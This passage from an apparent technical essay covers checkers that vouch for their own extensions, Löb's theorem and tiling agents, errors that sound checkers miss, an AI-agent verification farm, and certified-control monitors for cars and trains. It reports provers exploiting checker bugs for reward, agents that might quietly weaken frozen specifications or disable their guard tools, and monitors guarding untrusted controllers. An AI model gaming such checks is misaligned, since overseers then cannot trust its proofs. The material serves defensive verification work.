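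Davis did this ten times. Level 3 added rules about equality, and later levels added splitting a problem into cases and rewriting expressions with known equations. Level 11 is a full theorem prover, and one step of a Level 11 proof can run a sequence of search procedures.

Each level is claimed to be faithful to Level 1, and the level before it checks the proof of that claim. Once Level 2 has accepted a proof that Level 3 is faithful to Level 1, there must also be a Level 1 proof of this, because Level 2 is itself faithful to Level 1. The same argument applies at every later level, so a user who trusts Level 1 and the system that runs it can also trust Level 11.

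Davis needed the intermediate levels because a direct Level 1 proof about the full prover was far too large to construct. Even the proof for Level 2 involved 4,188 theorems and took up 1.7 gigabytes. About 80% of its definitions and theorems came from general libraries that the later levels could reuse.

Milawa's search procedures found these proofs before anyone had a reason to trust those procedures. Davis compares a prover that verifies itself to a person answering "Do you ever lie?" Milawa avoids this problem because the prover only produces the proofs, and an already installed checker examines them.

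A fidelity proof is about the new checker's definition in the logic, but the host runs a compiled program. If the Lisp system compiled the definition wrongly, the proof would be about a different checker from the one running. To guard against this, Davis tried to check all the proofs on 18 combinations of computer and Lisp system. Eleven runs finished, taking from 19 hours to 13 days. The others crashed or ran out of memory, but none rejected a proof.

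Davis and Myreen later replaced the ordinary Lisp system with Jitawa, which has 8,200 lines of verified machine code. They used HOL4 to prove that Milawa's logic is sound, that its core follows the logic, and that Jitawa runs the core correctly. HOL4, a short startup program and the processor remain in the trusted computing base. Installing all the levels took five days on Jitawa, about eight times as long as on a leading Lisp system.

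### What the new levels saved

Davis constructed proofs of two lemmas at different levels. The proof sizes are in millions of conses, the linked pairs from which Lisp builds its data.

| Checker | Size, lemma A | Checking time, lemma A | Size, lemma B | Checking time, lemma B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 3,681 | 11,440 seconds | no proof completed | no proof completed |
| Level 2 | 441 | 2,968 seconds | 8,289 | 31,451 seconds |
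| Level 7 | 36 | 332 seconds | 222 | 1,874 seconds |
| Level 9 | 76 | 50 seconds | 129 | 440 seconds |
| Level 11 | 0.8 | 12.6 seconds | 27 | 163 seconds |

From Level 1 to Level 11, the proof of lemma A became about 4,600 times smaller and 900 times faster to check. The gains vary between proofs, and Davis warns against quoting one figure per level. Between Levels 7 and 9, for example, the proof of lemma A doubled in size while its checking time fell by 85%.

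Part of the reduction in size comes from moving work into the checker. A Level 11 proof mostly records which search procedures to run, and the checker runs them again. For lemma A, checking took about as long as the original search, which took 12.3 seconds. This is unsuitable for a host that needs checking to be much faster than finding, but the host can stop at a lower level.

The attempt to prove Lemma B at Level 1 used up 32 gigabytes of memory, so on that machine a gate with Level 1 would have refused the claim, while a gate with Level 2 could admit it. An extension of this kind makes the gate more useful in practice by reducing the time and memory that certificates need. It never admits a claim that the original rules wouldn't permit with enough time and memory, because fidelity means that every claim the new checker can accept has a proof of some length under the original rules.

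Other systems use the same approach for individual procedures. Davis cites work by Chaieb and Nipkow, who verified a procedure for deciding statements about adding and comparing whole numbers, then ran it directly in Isabelle. The verified procedure was reportedly 200 times faster than an equivalent version that constructed each proof in full. *Performance Engineering of Proof-Based Software* presents a rewriting engine that does not add to the trusted code. Its users have built a generator of cryptographic code whose output runs in Google Chrome.

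### Why the old checker cannot vouch for the truth

The fidelity claim is only that one kind of proof can be converted into another, not that the conclusions are true, so the old checker can accept it without proving its own soundness. The people who installed the old checker still have to believe that its rules are sound, because a checker with unsound rules might accept a false fidelity claim.

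A host might want the old checker to certify the stronger claim that whatever the new checker accepts is true. Suppose the new checker accepts everything that the old one does, and the old one can prove this. A proof that the new checker is sound would then show that the old one is sound too, and so never accepts a proof of False. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out such a proof, because a system of axioms that meets the conditions of his first theorem cannot prove its own consistency.

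Löb's theorem extends this from False to every statement A:

If a system proves "if A has a proof in this system, then A is true", then it already proves A.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*, the theorem came out of a question Leon Henkin asked in 1952 about sentences that assert their own provability. Martin Löb answered it three years later. Gödel's second theorem is the special case in which A is False, because "if False has a proof, then False" means that False has no proof.

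The proof of Löb's theorem uses a self-referential sentence. Assume that the system proves "if A has a proof, then A". Let B be a sentence that is equivalent, within the system, to "if B has a proof, then A". Gödel showed how to construct such sentences. Then:

1. If B has a proof, so does "if B has a proof, then A", because the two are equivalent.
2. If B has a proof, someone can write out the steps of checking it, which gives a proof of "B has a proof".
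3. Combining these two proofs gives a proof of A. So if B has a proof, A has one too.
4. By assumption, if A has a proof, then A. So if B has a proof, then A.
5. The system can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves "if B has a proof, then A". This is equivalent to B, so it proves B.
6. B now has a proof, so by line 4 the system proves A.

The host runs into difficulty as soon as the old checker has to confirm that a verdict of the new one is correct. Suppose that, for the scheme in which pumps need tokens to start, the old checker accepts a proof of "if the new checker accepts a proof that the scheme is safe, then the scheme is safe". Since the new checker accepts everything the old one does, the old checker's rules also prove "if the old checker accepts a proof that the scheme is safe, then the scheme is safe". By Löb's theorem, those rules already prove that the scheme is safe.

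So the old checker can guarantee a particular verdict only if it could have reached that verdict itself. A guarantee for all verdicts would also cover statements like 1 = 2, and a system that could prove that guarantee would also prove 1 = 2.

A stronger system can prove the old checker sound, which the old checker cannot do itself. HOL4 could prove Milawa sound because higher-order logic has stronger axioms than Milawa's logic. For the same reason, the soundness proof that the Lean4Lean project is working towards will need some assumption beyond Lean's own axioms. The host could also add the old checker's soundness as an axiom, which would let it certify the program that searches for its own certificate. Unlike a faithful extension, adding this axiom widens what the gate can admit.

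### Machines that approve their successors

Some proposals require more than fidelity. In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a program that works on its tasks while searching for proofs about its own code. Its axioms describe its hardware, environment, initial program and utility, a measure of success. The program rewrites its code if it finds a proof that the rewrite would lead to more expected utility than leaving the code alone and continuing to search. The rewrite can change any part of the program, including the proof searcher.

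The Gödel machine must prove a theorem about results in the world, so a proof that the new code is faithful to the old rules would not be enough. Schmidhuber acknowledged that the machine must ignore improvements whose benefit it cannot prove. Gödel's theorems guarantee that there will be some true claims it cannot prove, but in practice the larger obstacle is probably that it is hard to prove anything useful about a complicated environment.

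Later systems have replaced the proofs with tests. In the 2026 conference paper *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos, Schmidhuber and colleagues study coding agents that edit their own code. Earlier systems of this kind usually built on the versions that scored best on programming tests. Wang and colleagues found that a version's score is a poor guide to how much its descendants will improve, so they use the descendants' scores instead. These scores can help choose which version to develop, but they do not guarantee how it will behave.

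*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, 2013) keeps the requirement of proof and asks when one agent can approve another. An agent "tiles" if it creates a similar or slightly better version of itself, which then does the same, according to LessWrong's *Tiling Agents*.

Suppose an agent acts only when it has proved, from a set of axioms T, that the action is safe. It wants to build a successor that follows the same rule with the same axioms. The agent knows that the successor will have a proof for every action, but not which actions the successor will take. To conclude that they will all be safe, the agent has to infer "this action is safe" from "T proves that this action is safe". Löb's theorem prevents it from making this inference in general. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call this the Löbian obstacle.

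The agent can approve a successor with weaker axioms. Let T₀ be ordinary arithmetic, let T₁ add the assumption that whatever T₀ proves is true, let T₂ add the same assumption about T₁, and so on. An agent that uses T₁₀ can approve a successor that uses T₉, which can approve one that uses T₈. But after ten generations the agent has only T₀ and cannot approve another successor in this way. Each generation can also prove less than the one before, which is the opposite of what a self-improving system is supposed to achieve.

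Simply letting the agent trust its own axioms would not work. In Yudkowsky's "procrastination paradox", an agent has to make sure someone eventually presses a button. Each day it may leave the job to the next day's agent if it can prove that someone will press the button later. If its axioms include "if we can prove that someone will press the button later, then someone will", Löb's theorem gives it a proof that someone will. Every agent finds this proof and waits, so nobody ever presses the button.

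Yudkowsky and Herreshoff proposed several partial solutions. One puts an unspecified whole number κ into the axioms. If the system proves a statement about κ, the agent may conclude that the statement holds for κ − 1, provided κ is greater than 0. For example, if a successor has proved that its plan is safe for κ steps, the agent may rely on it for κ − 1 steps. This lets every generation use the same axioms, but the agent can never fully trust its successor's conclusions.

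In *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* (2015), Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar used HOL4 to implement the inference from "this statement has a proof" to the statement itself. The inference relies on an extra axiom, which says that a very large set exists. The set is large enough to contain a model of higher-order logic, so anything provable without the extra axiom is true in the model. They also showed how to ensure that a statement means the same inside the model as outside it. With an infinite series of such axioms, they extended the method to systems that replace themselves. This doesn't contradict Löb's theorem, because the proofs that the system trusts don't use the axiom that justifies trusting them. But someone outside the system has to accept these axioms, which are much stronger than those of ordinary higher-order logic.

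An agent could also use Milawa's method and approve any successor that provably acts only when the action can be proved safe under the original rules. This is enough for a gate, because the host has already decided to trust those rules. It is not enough for Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's agent, which must prove that the consequences of building a successor are safe, as it must for any other action. The method also fixes the axioms permanently. A successor that uses a stronger axiom would fail the fidelity test whenever the axiom proved something new, even if the axiom were true, so a person would have to decide whether to accept the axiom.

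## Errors that a sound checker does not catch

When a sound checker accepts a proof, the obligation it read follows from its rules. To conclude that a program is safe, the host also needs the obligation to state the right policy, the parser to read it correctly, and the translation of the program into logic to be correct. The run-time system must then run the program as the logic describes, and the reported verdict must match the checker's. Each of these has gone wrong in documented cases.

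### Valid proofs of the wrong statement

The argument for the gate shows that it admits only members of S, the set of things the written policy permits. The host also needs S to contain only things people meant to permit. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) calls a formal specification sound if it allows only intended behaviour, and complete if it allows all intended behaviour. No program can check either property automatically, because only the user knows what they intended.

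In *IronSpec*, Goldweber, Yu and colleagues describe a typical mistake, in which the specification for a sorting program requires the output to be in ascending order but doesn't mention the input. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this specification, and the proof is easy. *IronSpec* reports ten mistakes in the specifications of six real verified systems. For example, the specification of an Amazon encryption library allowed an encryption function to return a single zero byte for every message. The library's actual code appeared to be correct, but incorrect code could also have passed verification.

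Mistakes in a specification can also hide one another. The QBFT protocol lets computers in a blockchain network agree on the next block even if some are dishonest. Its specification restricted dishonest computers too much in one way and was too loose in two others, one of which let them forge honest computers' signatures. The safety proof passed only because these mistakes cancelled out. When Goldweber and colleagues lifted the restriction, the proof failed, and they could construct a case that violated the safety property.

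Researchers test AI provers on collections of mathematical problems stated in Lean, and these collections give an idea of how common misstatements are. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) examined five such collections and their variants, about 10,000 problems including duplicates. Its tools raised 4,833 warnings, 398 of them with machine-checkable evidence of a fault. These 398 include 79 counterexamples, which are values that make the supposed theorem false, and 199 improper axioms, all in one collection. If a file declares a claim as an axiom, a prover can "prove" the claim by citing it.

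Many of the other warnings are about arithmetic. Lean gives every operation a result, so 2 / 0 is 0, and 2 − 3 is 0 for natural numbers. Suppose a warehouse requires that stock minus orders never be negative. With natural numbers, this holds even for an order of 30 from a stock of 20, because 20 − 30 is 0.

*miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) found errors in about 40% of the formal statements in one widely used collection. Some misstatements make a true claim impossible to prove, which wastes the producer's time but lets nothing dangerous through the gate. Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested two provers on 20 such statements, and neither solved any. After they corrected the statements, one prover solved three and the other solved two.

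A statement that is too weak is more dangerous because it is easier to prove than the real claim. In 2025 the AI system Aristotle proved a formal version of problem 124 from a well-known list of problems by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The formal version was weaker than Erdős had intended, and nobody noticed until Aristotle found a trivial proof. When Nguyễn reported the proof on a Lean forum in *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025), Kevin Buzzard replied that somebody first had to confirm that the statement was correct.

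A dishonest producer can also change what a correct-looking statement means. Rute (2025), in *A better Lean checker*, redefined "+" as multiplication and then proved "1 + 0 = 0", which is true because 1 × 0 = 0. Lean's official tools accepted the proof and displayed the statement as "1 + 0 = 0". Rute proposed that the checker compare the proved statement with a reference written by someone other than the producer. Proof-carrying code already follows this rule, since the host generates the proof obligation itself.

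### Reading, translating, running and reporting

Even if the statement is right, the program that reads it can misread it. Philipp found that DRAT-trim, the program that converts and checks DRAT proofs, treats a number with a leading zero as octal (base 8). A formula with the two clauses "x8" and "not x10" is satisfied when x8 is true and x10 is false. But if the second clause is written in the file as −010, DRAT-trim reads it as "not x8". The two clauses then contradict each other, so DRAT-trim accepts a one-line proof that the formula has no solution.

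The SMT solver Sundance had a similar fault. An input file can contain commands to assume x = 1, withdraw that assumption, assume x = 2, and then check whether a solution exists. Sundance ignored the withdrawal and produced a correct proof that x cannot be both 1 and 2. Philipp's verified checker accepted the proof, even though it was for a different problem from the one in the file. To avoid this, the checker has to parse the file itself and compare the certificate with the result.

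Translation errors are harder to notice. Verus, a tool for verifying Rust programs, turns a program and its specification into queries for the SMT solver z3. Philipp knows of three bugs in the part of Verus that reads the program. One makes Verus treat two different bit-shift expressions as equal. Such a bug can let a program pass even though its specification is false. The query then has no solution, so z3 answers it correctly and a certificate for that answer is valid.

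Faults of this kind also occur at the output stage of a verified system. CompCert is a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that the compiled code behaves like the source. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (2022) traces several bugs to the specification and to unproved parts of the compiler, such as the code that writes out each processor instruction. It recommends testing the specification of the instructions against real processors.

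Two cases from 2026 show how a run-time system can undermine a proof. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, Kiran Gopinathan describes testing lean-zip, a compression program that AI agents wrote and verified in Lean. One of its main theorems states that decompressing a compressed file smaller than a gigabyte gives back the original. Gopinathan removed the theorems and documentation so that a Claude agent would not know the code was verified, then had the agent look for bugs. The agent ran the program about 106 million times on altered inputs and found no memory errors in the verified code.

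It did find two faults elsewhere. One was in Lean's run-time system, which reserves 24 bytes plus the size of the data. For a size of 2⁶⁴ − 1, this sum wraps round to 23, and the program could then write far more data than the reserved space holds. The other was in lean-zip's archive parser, which had no proofs. The parser used the file size stated in the archive without checking it, so a 156-byte archive with a stated size in the exabytes made the parser run out of memory and crash.

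This is good evidence that the proofs prevented memory errors, though it comes from a short test of one program. It is weaker evidence about whether the theorems cover everything a user wants. For example, the decompression theorem alone would also hold for a "compressor" that returned every file unchanged.

The security company Trail of Bits found that, for a one-byte substring at an extremely high position in a string, Lean's logical definition gives an empty string, but its compiled code returned the whole string. A proof that uses both results can show that an empty string equals a non-empty one, which makes anything provable. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* uses this to "prove" the theorem in a few lines.

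The proof kernel worked correctly here. Because the proof relied on compiled code, Lean listed an extra axiom among those the theorem depends on, and a host that accepts only the standard axioms would have rejected the theorem. Lean's developers fixed the disagreement within five days of the report.

Finally, the code that reports the verdict can be wrong. Philipp tested one of his verified checkers by swapping the commands that end the program after acceptance and rejection. The altered checker printed "verified" for every certificate it rejected, yet it still passed verification, because the soundness theorem did not cover the output. Philipp then changed the design so that the program can call the accepting command only where it has a proof of the claim.

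Before version 4.20, a bug in Lean's search command `apply?` could make Lean report no error even though no theorem had passed the proof kernel. According to Ammanamanchi and colleagues, at least three proofs published for the AI prover DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on this bug. They warn that a prover rewarded for accepted proofs during training will learn to exploit such bugs.

### Philipp's verification farm

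Philipp, who works at the German security company secunet, set out to make this whole chain explicit and calls the result a verification farm. AI agents, mostly Claude Opus 5.5, wrote every theory, proof and line of code, and no human reviewed the code or the proofs. The farm produces checkers for the answers of SAT solvers, SMT solvers and the rule-based solver clingo.

Work on a checker goes through these steps:

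1. A person decides what to build. Agents write a specification in Isabelle, which defines the problem and states what acceptance must guarantee.
2. The person checks that the specification means what it should. Separate agents look for counterexamples, and each one they find becomes a test that the checker must reject.
3. The specification is now frozen. The agents that implement it may report a problem with it, but tools block them from changing it.
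4. Agents prove in Isabelle that a checker meets the specification, and Isabelle generates a reference checker from the definitions.
5. Other agents write a faster checker in Rust. Verus verifies it against a line-by-line copy of the Isabelle specification.
6. Another agent rebuilds everything from scratch and repeats the tests, since an agent's report on its own work does not count as evidence.

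Every checker comes with a trust manifest that lists what users still have to trust, including any unproved assumptions, the parsers, the code that prints the verdict and the tools whose output nobody checks. A separate tool searches the code for ways of skipping a proof and raises an error if it finds any that are not in the manifest.

Freezing a specification prevents an agent that cannot prove a theorem from quietly replacing it with an easier one, but the frozen specification can still be wrong.

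The agents wrote about 132,000 lines in Isabelle and Rust. A person has to review about 5,100 lines of specification, including the copies for Verus. But the trusted code also includes roughly 9,800 lines of parsers, output code and process tools that nobody reviewed. This figure is somewhat too high because it counts whole files, including parts whose output the checkers verify. The farm relies on tests and, where possible, a second implementation to check the unreviewed code.

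#### What the farm checked

Verus relies on z3, so the fast checkers would normally depend on a solver that the farm is supposed to distrust. To address this, the agents used their certificate-writing version of z3 and ran the farm's checkers on the queries from their own verification. They certified all 3,726 queries from 20 Rust packages, including the three fast checkers. Both the fast checker and the Isabelle reference checker accepted 3,710 of the queries, and a separate Isabelle checker handled the other 16. The Isabelle checkers do not depend on Verus, so the argument does not rest only on the fast checkers checking themselves.

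Certifying a query does not show that Verus formed it correctly. Another program, the validator, redoes the last step of Verus's translation and compares the result with the query Verus sent. It succeeded on all 3,726 queries. The earlier steps, from Rust to Verus's internal language, remain trusted.

For clingo, both checkers accepted 15,662 proofs that a problem had no solution, that a solution was valid or that it was the best possible. Another 31 runs produced no valid proof, as did the runs that used unsupported options.

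The project also found soundness defects in three proof checkers and five solvers. Besides DRAT-trim's octal bug, the unverified checker lrat-check accepted the empty clause without any hints, and lrat-trim accepted a proof that a formula had no solution when it had one. The solvers were z3, Sundance, Boolector, Bitwuzla and clasp, which is the solver inside clingo. Within three days of Philipp's reports, maintainers had fixed both reported defects in clasp and two of the three in z3.

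#### What the agents' own tests missed

The validator depends on a formal definition of Verus's internal language. Four of six independent reviews of this definition found faults, and each time the validator had reported complete success.

In the fourth review, an agent constructed a false query that the farm reported as both validated and certified. The validator and the SMT checker had separate parsers that split one specially written name differently, so the validator approved one reading of the query and the checker certified another. Afterwards, the agents gave both parsers the same rules for splitting text and compared them on two million random or altered inputs without finding a difference.

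The parser for queries about binary numbers had no second implementation. Philipp reports that 15 of 18 deliberate changes to it passed the agents' original tests. Three of these would have made the checker unsound, including one that swapped "greater than" with "greater than or equal to". The agents needed 101 new tests to detect all 18.

Philipp then ran a catalogue of deliberate defects through the whole farm, including false certificates, weakened specifications and tests that could not fail. The verified checkers rejected every false certificate, and the validator rejected every faulty translation. The process tools, which protect the specifications and enforce the manifest, had six gaps that let some defects through. After fixes, they stopped every defect in the catalogue, but the fixes were written with that catalogue in mind, so this does not show how the tools would handle new defects.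 The tools also run under the same user account as the agents, so an agent might be able to disable them deliberately.

These results come from one author using one laptop. Apart from the three checkers, the packages were Philipp's own examples, many written to explore the features that the certificates had to support, so complete coverage of them is weak evidence about code from elsewhere. Other people can recheck the certificates and proofs, but the account of the reviews covers only one project. The reviewing agents also came from the same family of models as the agents that wrote the code, so both may have missed some of the same errors.

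### How well people and models review specifications

People usually check a specification by reading it, but they can misunderstand it. Many safety policies use temporal logic, which adds words such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. For example, the usual formula for "whenever a request arrives, a reply eventually follows" also holds for a server that sends one reply after a thousand requests. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022), a study of how people misread such formulas, points out that a verification tool will apply a misunderstood property without warning.

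Training may not be enough to prevent this. *STL* (2023) concludes from tests with people that temporal-logic specifications are not inherently easy to interpret, and that experts in formal methods overestimate how easy they are. A specification that looks right to an expert may therefore still be wrong. Review can still find some of these errors. Goldweber and colleagues describe a study in which researchers found 16 bugs in three verified distributed systems, largely by careful manual work. Two of the bugs were in specifications.

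Code review and coverage reports, which show the lines a verification tool has examined, also miss mistakes. *Verifying Verified Code* (2021) found bugs that had remained in the specifications of verified code for years.

AI models can read far more specifications than people can, but they raise many false alarms. Ammanamanchi and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to check 92 problems with known errors for six types of error. It detected 91% of the errors, but only 24% of its warnings were correct. Both models they tested were better at detecting missing conditions and wrong definitions than formulas that changed the meaning of a sentence. These models can help a person decide what to read first, but a host should not treat their approval as evidence that a specification is right.

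### Counterexamples and test cases

A counterexample is easier to judge than a whole specification, because a person only has to decide whether one case should be allowed. The reviews of Philipp's farm found their faults this way. Programs can also search for vacuous specifications, which hold for trivial reasons. For instance, a theorem that starts from contradictory assumptions is true whatever it concludes. Goldweber and colleagues mention a verified financial program that let users spend the same money twice. Its proof passed because part of the specification was vacuous.

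People can test a specification directly on cases where they already know the right answer. For a sorting program, they can try to prove that the specification rejects the output [1, 42, 100] for the input [1, 6, 7, 2]. If that fails, they can try to prove that the specification allows this output. Such a proof would confirm that the specification contains a mistake.

Goldweber and colleagues wrote 70 such proofs for variants of five small specifications with planted mistakes. Only 21 of the proofs needed extra help from a person. Together they found every mistake, but no single proof was enough, and two of the 21 written for the sorting specification found nothing. Planted mistakes in small specifications are presumably easier to find than real ones, but the same method also found the three mistakes in the QBFT specification. A simpler automatic check, which warns when a specification leaves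 part of the output unconstrained, led to the discovery of five of the ten mistakes in real systems.

Another method makes small changes to the specification and checks whether the existing proof still works. If the proof also works for a stricter version, the original may allow something that the program never does. A person then decides whether the original should allow it. For one blockchain system, Goldweber and colleagues generated 110 variants, and seven remained after filtering. One was a false alarm, and the other six revealed real limitations in how the specification described attackers.

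Known false statements can test the rest of the chain. GasStationManager (2025), in *A more robust RL pipeline?*, suggests including them when training an AI prover. If the system accepts a proof of one, something between the parser and the reported verdict must be wrong. A host could do the same with programs known to be unsafe. But passing these tests would rule out only the faults they trigger.

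### Writing the policy twice

Comparing two formal versions of a policy can expose mistakes where they disagree. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) translates a sentence into a formula, translates the formula back into ordinary language, and then translates that text into a second formula. A difference between the formulas helps locate the error. The formulas may agree and still both be wrong, because an error in the first translation can carry over into the second.

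Existing software can provide the comparison instead. Philipp's agents compared their definition of clingo's rules with clingo's answers on 958 small programs and found no differences. Comparison also exposed a problem in the published standard for SMT solvers: one rule for reading a string of bits as a floating-point number (the usual computer format for fractional numbers), taken literally, gave different results from z3 on 12,867 inputs. The agents implemented the evidently intended reading, and the reviewers recorded the difference.

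Deciding whether two formulas mean the same thing is hard. Logical equivalence is too weak a test because any two theorems imply each other, even "2 + 2 = 4" and "there are infinitely many primes". *SemantEq* (Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues, 2026) points out that a stronger prover therefore lets more unrelated pairs pass. In the paper's tests, under two of the four prompts, a language model proved both implications for about two in five pairs that did not mean the same thing. The paper's alternative test requires a chain of permitted steps, such as rearranging a formula, that turns one statement into the other.

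A gate can avoid this problem by requiring every proposal to satisfy both versions, much as it can require two checkers to accept each certificate. If two chemists each compiled a table of reacting pairs, the warehouse could test every storage plan against both, and each table would cover pairs the other left out. But both tables would omit reactions that no chemist knows about, and two chemists working from the same outdated handbook would probably leave out the same pairs.

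## Certificates about vehicles and other physical systems

A certificate about a car depends on brakes, tyres and whatever is on the road, and someone has to describe these in a model before anyone can prove anything about them. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle 40 metres ahead. The policy is that the car must always be able to stop in time. According to the model, full braking takes 6 m/s off the speed every second, so the stopping distance is

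v² / (2 × 6) = 400 / 12 = 33.3 metres.

This is less than 40, so the checker accepts. If the model also includes a half-second delay between the command and the brakes responding, the car covers 10 metres before it starts to slow down. It now needs 43.3 metres in total, so the checker rejects the same gap.

The proof is valid in both cases, and only the model has changed. If the real car has the delay and the model omits it, a sound checker accepts a correct proof and the car hits the obstacle at about 6 m/s. Misstated software specifications cause the same kind of failure, but here the missing fact is a physical property of a machine, so someone has to measure it.

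### Evidence from a laser scanner

The certificate also needs the figure of 40 metres, which comes from the car's perception software. This software usually includes large neural networks that nobody knows how to verify. *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) proposes a way to keep the software out of the trusted computing base. The main controller must send each proposed action with evidence that the action is safe. A small monitor checks the evidence and either passes the action on or brakes.

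A conventional monitor would examine the road itself, which is difficult in snow. A LiDAR scanner measures distances with laser pulses, some of which bounce off snowflakes. A monitor that brakes only when at least 10% of the reflections are close can miss a motorcycle that fills less than 10% of the view. If the threshold is much lower, snow will keep stopping the car. A monitor that could recognise snow would need complicated software of its own.

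In certified control, the controller removes the snow and sends a selection of the remaining points. Each point is direct evidence, since a reflection from 50 metres away means that nothing blocked the laser's path up to there. The monitor checks three things:

- **Distance.** Every point is at least the stopping distance away.
- **Spread.** Each row of points reaches both edges of the lane, and the rows extend from the top of the area to the bottom.
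- **Density.** Neighbouring points in a row are no further apart than a fixed limit, and neither are neighbouring rows.

If the spacing limit within a row is 10 centimetres, an obstacle wider than that would have blocked at least one pulse. A controller that wrongly deletes the reflections from a fallen branch leaves a hole in the row, so the density check fails. The scanner signs each point to stop the controller from inventing points to fill the hole.

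Jackson and colleagues proved by hand that the monitor's 32 lines of Python carry out these checks. To show that a passing certificate rules out an obstacle, they also proved a lemma about points on a line, which the SMT solver z3 confirmed for 3 to 99 points.

Jackson and colleagues make a mistake in going from one line to a whole grid. Suppose the rows are 20 centimetres apart and each point may lie up to 2 centimetres above or below its row's nominal height. They conclude that a wide enough obstacle can be at most 22 centimetres tall. But the points in the upper row may all be 2 centimetres too high and those in the lower row 2 centimetres too low, which leaves room for an obstacle of almost 24 centimetres. Counting the 2-centimetre allowance twice fixes this. The solver could not have found the mistake, because it checked only the lemma.

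The controller has 2,162 lines of code, almost 70 times as many as the monitor has. Most of them belong to two general-purpose libraries, and only 98 are specific to generating certificates. On a real car the difference would probably be much larger, because this controller uses no machine learning.

The tests used a one-tenth-scale model car, with confetti as snow. The monitor accepted certificates that left out the confetti points when there was enough room ahead. Jackson and colleagues then altered the controller to filter out plastic cables, which stood in for fallen branches, and the monitor rejected the certificates. These demonstrations did not measure how often the monitor makes mistakes.

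The prototype did not sign the laser points, so a malicious controller could still have made them up. Signing seems fast enough to be practical, since one method took 1.4 milliseconds to sign and verify 100 points. The certificate also cannot distinguish a paper bag from a rock of the same size, and it can miss tall, thin objects.

### Lane lines and railway signs

Jackson and colleagues also designed a lane-line certificate, which contains a signed camera image and the controller's estimate of where the lines are. The monitor checks that the lines are parallel and the right distance apart, and that they match markings in the image. On recorded drives with openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, the monitor caught several wrong estimates, all of which openpilot corrected within a few seconds. It also rejected certificates when paint had faded or other cars hid the lines.

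A camera image cannot always show whether a line is on the road or on a concrete barrier beside it. Another certificate therefore includes laser points on each line, and the monitor checks that they lie on the ground. The monitor correctly rejected a strip of tape that looked like a lane line but was on a raised platform. However, it has to rely on the controller's estimate of where the ground is.

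In a separate test of the lane certificate, simple malicious controllers sent wrong lines, altered images, old images or nothing. The monitor detected all four attacks. But it accepted images up to 0.8 seconds old. A car at 20 m/s travels 16 metres in that time, so the braking model would have to include this delay too.

*Certified Control for Train Sign Classification* (2023) applies the idea to a locomotive in a shunting yard. A neural network finds signs in camera images, and a monitor confirms each one with simpler image processing. The monitor can catch a false detection but not a missed sign, because a missed sign produces no certificate to check. The laser certificate avoids this problem because the car brakes unless the controller shows that the road is clear. To get the same protection, the train's controller would have to certify the absence of signs.

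*Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control* (2024) adds a formal model of the train's steering system that can block unsafe commands and is meant to handle missed signs. The paper also shows a real sign that the monitor wrongly rejected.

### Barrier certificates

A barrier certificate covers the system's whole future, whereas the braking certificate covers a single moment. It uses a function h of the system's state that is zero or positive in every starting state and negative in every unsafe state. The system can never move from a state where h is zero or positive to one where h is negative.

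For a car with gap d and speed v, we can use the distance that would be left after an emergency stop:

h = d − v²/12

A car that reaches the obstacle while still moving has d = 0 and v > 0, so h is negative. If the car brakes at b m/s², the gap shrinks by v metres per second and the speed falls by b, so h changes at the rate

h′ = −v + bv/6.

Under full braking, b is 6 and the rate is 0, so h stays constant. If the car starts braking 40 metres from the obstacle at 20 m/s, h stays at 6.7 until the car stops, 6.7 metres short of the obstacle.

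A car that always braked fully would be useless, so the usual condition lets h fall, but more slowly as it approaches zero. For a system whose state x changes at the rate f(x, u) under the command u, the inequality to check is

∇h(x) · f(x, u) ≥ −α h(x),

where α is a positive constant and ∇h lists how quickly h changes with each variable. The left side is h′. If every state with h(x) ≥ 0 has an allowed command that satisfies the inequality, h is a control barrier function. In the example with α = 1, the condition is −20 + 20b/6 ≥ −6.7, so the car has to brake at 4 m/s² or more, not at the full 6.

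For more complicated systems, researchers often cannot find a suitable h by hand, so they train a neural network to act as h. Training tests the inequality only at sample states, but a proof has to cover every state. One way to do this is to divide the states into boxes and calculate a lower bound on h′ + h for each box. For example, one box might contain every gap d from 40 to 41 metres and every speed v from 19 to 20 m/s, with the car braking at 5 m/s². Then h′ + h equals d − v/6 − v²/12, which is smallest when d = 40 and v = 20, where it is about 3.3. This is positive, so one calculation proves the inequality for the whole box.

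The number of boxes can grow quickly with the number of variables. If we divide each variable's range into 100 parts, two variables give 10,000 boxes and six give a trillion. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) calculates upper and lower bounds by passing linear functions through the network, instead of using the SMT solvers for nonlinear arithmetic that earlier tools relied on. In the paper's benchmarks, the method outperformed those tools and handled significantly larger networks. The method can prove that a system can stay within a safe set, but it can't yet prove that the system will reach a goal.

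These checks are less convenient for a gate than the ones in earlier sections. Anyone can check the braking barrier with a few lines of algebra, but a checker for a neural barrier has to analyze a network over a whole range of states. Such a checker may be a large program and need a lot of computation. The producer could help by sending the boxes and their bounds, so the checker only has to confirm them.

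### A simple controller in reserve

The Simplex architecture, which Jackson and colleagues compare with their own, runs two controllers in parallel. One performs well but is hard to verify, and the other is simple and carefully built. The designers work out a recovery region, the set of states from which the simple controller can always keep the system safe. When the system reaches the edge of this region, the simple controller takes over. The Boeing 777 similarly has a backup controller based on the control laws of the older 747.

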